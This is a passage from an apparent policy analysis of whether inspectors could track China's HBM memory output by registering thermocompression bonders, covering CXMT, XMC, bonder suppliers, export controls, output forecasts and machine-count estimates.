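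CXMT's bonding method is uncertain. DIGITIMES and Zakaria's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* both report that CXMT chose MR-MUF, SK hynix's oven process. But Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, consider it debatable whether CXMT uses MR-MUF or the film process.

The answer affects which machines inspectors should count. The film process needs a TC bonder to attach every layer, but a precise flip-chip bonder might be able to place the dies for an 8-high MR-MUF stack. CXMT was still struggling to make 8-high HBM3 reliably in June 2026, according to Wang and colleagues. It plans to mass-produce 12-high stacks in 2027, according to Newsquawk's *China's CXMT plans to mass-produce 12-high HBM next year*. Those stacks would probably require TC bonders with either process.

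CXMT may not own all the bonders that stack its memory. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron stack their own dies, but TrendForce reported in May 2024 that CXMT had developed HBM samples with the packaging firm Tongfu Microelectronics. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Tongfu and another large packager, JCET, are building capacity to stack CXMT's dies. CXMT is also setting up HBM packaging subsidiaries in Shanghai. A register of only the machines at CXMT's own plants could therefore miss most of the relevant bonders.

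A count of TC bonders would miss any HBM made by XMC, a chip manufacturer in Wuhan that is developing HBM with hybrid bonding instead. Its parent company, YMTC, already uses hybrid bonding to make flash memory. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* reports that XMC is adapting that technology to HBM and has bought equipment to process about 3,000 wafers a month. In January 2026 XMC was still developing its TSV process. It also needs DRAM dies from another company, most likely CXMT.

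Other firms could join them. TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) reports that the memory maker JHICC was in the early stages of verifying an older type of HBM. *China advanced packaging maker SJ Semiconductor starts US$1.5bn 3DIC project* (Li, 2026) reports that SJ Semiconductor, a packaging firm, has started building a plant in Shanghai for stacked chips. The plant is meant for AI, data-centre and other high-performance chips, but the skills and some of the equipment could also be used for memory.

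Inspectors would also need to find out who makes Huawei's HBM. Downing reports that Huawei ships it under its own name without saying who the manufacturer is. The supplier might be CXMT, XMC, a foreign firm or a factory that Huawei runs with partners. Without knowing this, inspectors would not know where to look for the bonders.

### Bonders from foreign makers

Hanmi has sold TC bonders to Chinese customers, but the number is not public. TrendForce's *Hanmi Semiconductor Rumored to Halt TC Bonder Exports to China* (2025) cites an earlier Korean report of growing demand from Chinese memory makers. Hanmi's foreign revenue in early 2025 does not show how many bonders went to China, because Micron's orders could account for all of it.

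In May 2025, EE Times China reported that Hanmi had told its Chinese clients it would stop shipping TC bonders. TrendForce treated this as a rumour, and Hanmi does not appear to have confirmed it publicly. Hanmi was still seeking Chinese buyers in 2026, since it unveiled its Wide TC Bonder in Shanghai that March and planned to sell packaging machines to Chinese firms. It may have stopped selling memory bonders to China while continuing to sell other equipment there.

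Even a complete halt would not remove the machines that Hanmi had already delivered. It could also make them harder to track, because Hanmi's engineers might stop visiting.

Chinese firms had plenty of time to buy bonders before any halt. According to Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, CXMT expected American sanctions in 2024 and stockpiled several years' worth of tools. AI Frontiers cites an analysis that CXMT had probably acquired enough equipment to make HBM through 2026 or 2027. Neither source gives the number of bonders in the stockpile, and some could still be in storage.

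Other makers' sales to China are no clearer. Besi publishes the most useful figures, but they cover everything it sells, including hybrid bonders and machines for ordinary packaging. Epoch AI reports that China accounted for about 27% of Besi's sales in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the fourth quarter. ASMPT has more than 500 TC bonding systems in mass production worldwide, so if only 8% were in China, that would be 40 machines. Used bonders add to the uncertainty.

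### Bonders made in China

Chinese equipment makers have at least one TC bonder for memory, the Loong series from PrecisioNext. In May 2025, EE Times China called PrecisioNext the country's only contender, according to TrendForce. The Loong bonders were unproven in mass production and supported only a few processes, such as TC-NCF. If CXMT uses MR-MUF, it might need a version modified to handle flux.

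Most of the other Chinese projects involve hybrid bonding:

- Maxwell has developed a hybrid bonder for joining memory dies.
- Naura, a large maker of etching tools, unveiled a hybrid bonder in March 2026, according to Epoch AI.
- ETNews reported in September 2026 that Naura, AMEC and Hwatsing were extending their existing technology to hybrid bonding, dicing and wafer thinning.
- U-Precision also offers equipment for HBM packaging, but Tom's Hardware could not establish what it does.

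In January 2026, Tom's Hardware found no indication of how ready these tools were for mass production, and warned that relying on new domestic equipment could slow yield improvements. China's equipment makers have state support and customers who cannot count on foreign supplies, so they may move faster than Hanwha, which took about five years to sell its first TC bonder. Huawei has also set up its own toolmaker, SiCarrier, to copy foreign equipment.

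Domestic bonders would weaken a register more than imported ones. Foreign makers can disclose their sales to China, and customs records can help check those disclosures. If PrecisioNext delivered a machine to a Chinese packager, the seller, the buyer and the government would share the same interests. Inspectors would therefore have to count new machines inside the Chinese maker's factory, as they would at SEMES.

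### Export rules for bonders

Published accounts disagree on whether export rules restrict sales of bonders for HBM. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that restrictions applied to advanced tools such as Hanmi's TC bonders for HBM3. Zakaria wrote later that year that export controls did not restrict the sale of bonding equipment for HBM. He cites an American rule for the tools that etch TSVs, but neither source cites one for bonders. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues may have been referring to Hanmi's reported decision to stop shipping, which would reconcile the two accounts.

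Sources from 2026 fit Zakaria's account better:

- In February, AI Frontiers listed equipment for hybrid bonding among the gaps in the American controls. It recommended restricting those tools, along with some for measuring alignment and cutting wafers, but did not discuss TC bonders.
- In June, Wang and colleagues wrote that CXMT and its packaging partners faced fewer export constraints in packaging than in making wafers.
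- Epoch AI marks hybrid bonders as free of export controls in a table of chip-stacking tools. The table does not include TC bonders.

CXMT was not on the American Entity List in February 2026. American firms need a licence to sell to companies on that list. The American government had considered adding CXMT in May 2025 but appeared to have shelved the idea for diplomatic reasons.

So foreign makers could probably still sell TC bonders to CXMT legally in the first half of 2026. This is less certain for December, because none of these sources quotes a rule on TC bonders, and the United States or South Korea could have changed its rules since then.

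If a sale needs no licence, no government has an application that names the buyer and the machine, so inspectors would have to rely on the makers' own records and coarse customs data. A licensing requirement would help a register even if governments approved every application. But a strict ban might push buyers towards front companies, used machines and domestic makers, all of which are harder to track.

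Tighter rules on TC bonders might not reduce China's output much. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues argue that Hanmi's newest bonders are "not that instrumental", because a factory can run older ones more slowly at little extra cost. They consider the equipment for making through-silicon vias (TSVs) more important.

### How much HBM China makes

Three published forecasts for 2026 range from under 2 million stacks to about 7 million. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues state theirs in stacks, but the other two need some interpretation.

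| Source | Date | Producers included | Stacks in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel, Kourabi and colleagues | September 2025 | CXMT | About 2 million |
| AI Frontiers | February 2026 | CXMT and other Chinese makers | About 7 million |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | CXMT and XMC | 1.2 to 1.6 million (calculated from its chip forecast) |

AI Frontiers writes that Chinese makers could produce about 7 million "dies", enough for 600,000 AI chips, assuming that each chip uses eight stacks and that 70% of the packaged chips work. "Dies" here must mean stacks, because 600,000 working chips would require 600,000 × 8 ÷ 0.7, or about 6.9 million, stacks. Seven million single dies would make only 875,000 8-high stacks, enough for about 77,000 working chips.

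Epoch AI estimates that CXMT and XMC will supply enough HBM for about 240,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips. Each chip contains four 8-high stacks, for a total of 960,000. Epoch AI assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT, and that Huawei gets all of XMC's output and 75% of CXMT's. Huawei's supply thus equals 85% of CXMT's output, so CXMT would make 1.13 million stacks and XMC 113,000. If 20% of the chips fail in packaging, as Epoch AI assumes for earlier Ascend chips, the combined total rises from 1.24 million to about 1.55 million.

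Timing explains some of the difference between the forecasts. Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT devoted 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025 and would devote nearly 30,000 by the end of 2026. With steady growth, it would start about 210,000 wafers during the year. They assume that 35% of the dies on each wafer are good and that 70% of the finished stacks work. With room for 450 dies on a wafer, as for SK hynix's HBM4, each wafer yields about 14 good 8-high stacks:

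450 × 0.35 ÷ 8 × 0.70 ≈ 13.8

The 210,000 wafers would eventually become 2.9 million stacks. But with Epoch AI's five-month lag, only about 111,000 of the wafers would be started early enough to end up in chips finished in 2026, which gives 1.5 million stacks. This is close to Epoch AI's figure, as expected, because Epoch AI uses the same wafer estimates.

Yield and wafer allocation could account for the rest. CXMT would need an overall yield of about 59% to get 7 million stacks from 210,000 wafers, and that is more than twice the yield Reuters' sources reported. CXMT could also devote more wafers to HBM. Newsquawk relays a Korean report that CXMT is converting about 20% of its DRAM output to HBM, whereas Wang and colleagues' figures imply less than 9% at the end of 2026. CXMT has a commercial reason to keep the share low, because ordinary DRAM currently earns higher margins and provides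 more than three times as many bits per wafer.

All three forecasts now look high for 2026. They assume CXMT would produce large quantities of HBM during the year, but in late October it was still preparing for limited production of HBM3E. Actual output could be well below 1 million stacks unless Huawei's unnamed supplier is a Chinese factory that analysts have missed. Two million stacks is still useful for testing the method, since CXMT could plausibly reach it in 2027.

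### From stacks back to machines

The formula for converting bonders into stacks also works in reverse:

machines = good stacks × bonds per stack ÷ (stack yield × placement rate × 8,760 hours × utilisation)

Suppose CXMT wants 2 million good 8-high stacks a year and its bonders work well. At a stack yield of 92%, which corresponds to 99% success per die, it has to start 2.17 million stacks and place 17.4 million dies. A machine that places 1,000 dies an hour and runs 80% of the time handles 7.0 million a year. CXMT would need 2.5 such machines, so 3 would be enough.

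In a much less favourable case, only 40% of the stacks work, so CXMT has to start 5 million and place 40 million dies. Each machine places 200 dies an hour and runs 60% of the time, which comes to about 1.05 million dies a year, so CXMT needs about 38 machines. The assumed rate of 200 is deliberately slow. With two heads per machine, it allows each head 36 seconds per die, whereas the semi-automatic Toray machine from 2013 takes 6 seconds.

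The table adds an intermediate case with Wang and colleagues' 70% stack yield and the lower end of Patel's 2022 range for placement rates. The cost figures use $2 million per machine, consistent with the 3 billion won Hong gives for a Hanmi bonder.

| Case | Dies per hour | Utilisation | Stack yield | Machines | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1,000 | 80% | 92% | 3 | $6 million |
| Intermediate | 500 | 60% | 70% | 9 | $18 million |
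| Slow | 200 | 60% | 40% | 38 | $76 million |

The world average gives a similar answer to the intermediate case. The average bonder in the estimated world fleet makes 125,000 to 180,000 12-high stacks a year, equivalent to about 190,000 to 270,000 8-high stacks. At that rate, making 2 million 8-high stacks in a year would take 8 to 11 bonders.

The 20% to 30% yield that Reuters' sources reported needs adjustment before it goes into this formula. It matches Wang and colleagues' overall yield of about 25%, which includes dies that fail on the wafer and never reach the bonder. If the 25% applied to finished stacks instead, the slow case would require about 61 machines.

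Making the 7 million stacks that AI Frontiers forecasts would take 9 to 133 bonders. Making 1.4 million stacks, the middle of the range implied by Epoch AI's forecast, would take 2 to 27.

Cost would not stop CXMT from buying the machines. Epoch AI uses a conservative price of $15 per gigabyte for smuggled HBM. At that price, 2 million 24-gigabyte stacks a year would be worth $720 million, almost ten times the cost of the bonders in the slow case.

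CXMT might need even fewer machines if it could place dies for 8-high MR-MUF stacks with flip-chip bonders. At 3,000 dies an hour and 80% utilisation, two flip-chip bonders could place the 40 million dies in the slow case. At a quarter of that speed, CXMT would need eight.

### What a few missing machines could hide

A register that missed a few dozen bonders could miss China's entire HBM output. Thirty-eight machines are about 4% to 5% of the world fleet, which probably numbers 700 to 1,000. That estimate is uncertain by 300 machines, so inspectors could not work out China's share by subtracting the bonders in other countries from the world total.

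A purchase of this size might also go unnoticed. The nine machines in the intermediate case would cost about 27 billion won, just below Hanmi's disclosure threshold for 2026, so CXMT could have bought them all in one order without Hanmi having to announce it. A packager such as JCET or Tongfu could also buy them for packaging processors and later convert them to memory production.

An upper bound also could not show that China was complying with a low limit. If a single two-head bonder tacks 3,500 dies an hour all year, and a separate press completes the joints, it can place enough dies for 3.8 million 8-high stacks. The bound therefore could not verify a limit of 2 million stacks a year if China had even one bonder. With 38 bonders, the bound would be about 146 million stacks, more than the world was expected to ship in 2026.

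If China declared no HBM production at a site and inspectors found ten TC bonders there with stages made for memory wafers, they would have good reason to investigate. But they would learn little from the bonders alone about how much memory the site had made. To estimate that, they would need the machines' logs or records of the wafers the site had received.

China's planned expansion would make the bonders harder to hide. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to devote 100,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2028. If front-end yield stayed at 35%, a full year at that rate would supply about 189 million good dies, and stacking them would take 72 bonders in the intermediate case. If yield rose to 70%, it would take 144. Unless CXMT switched to hybrid bonding or its machines became much faster, it would need a fleet comparable to those of the large memory makers.
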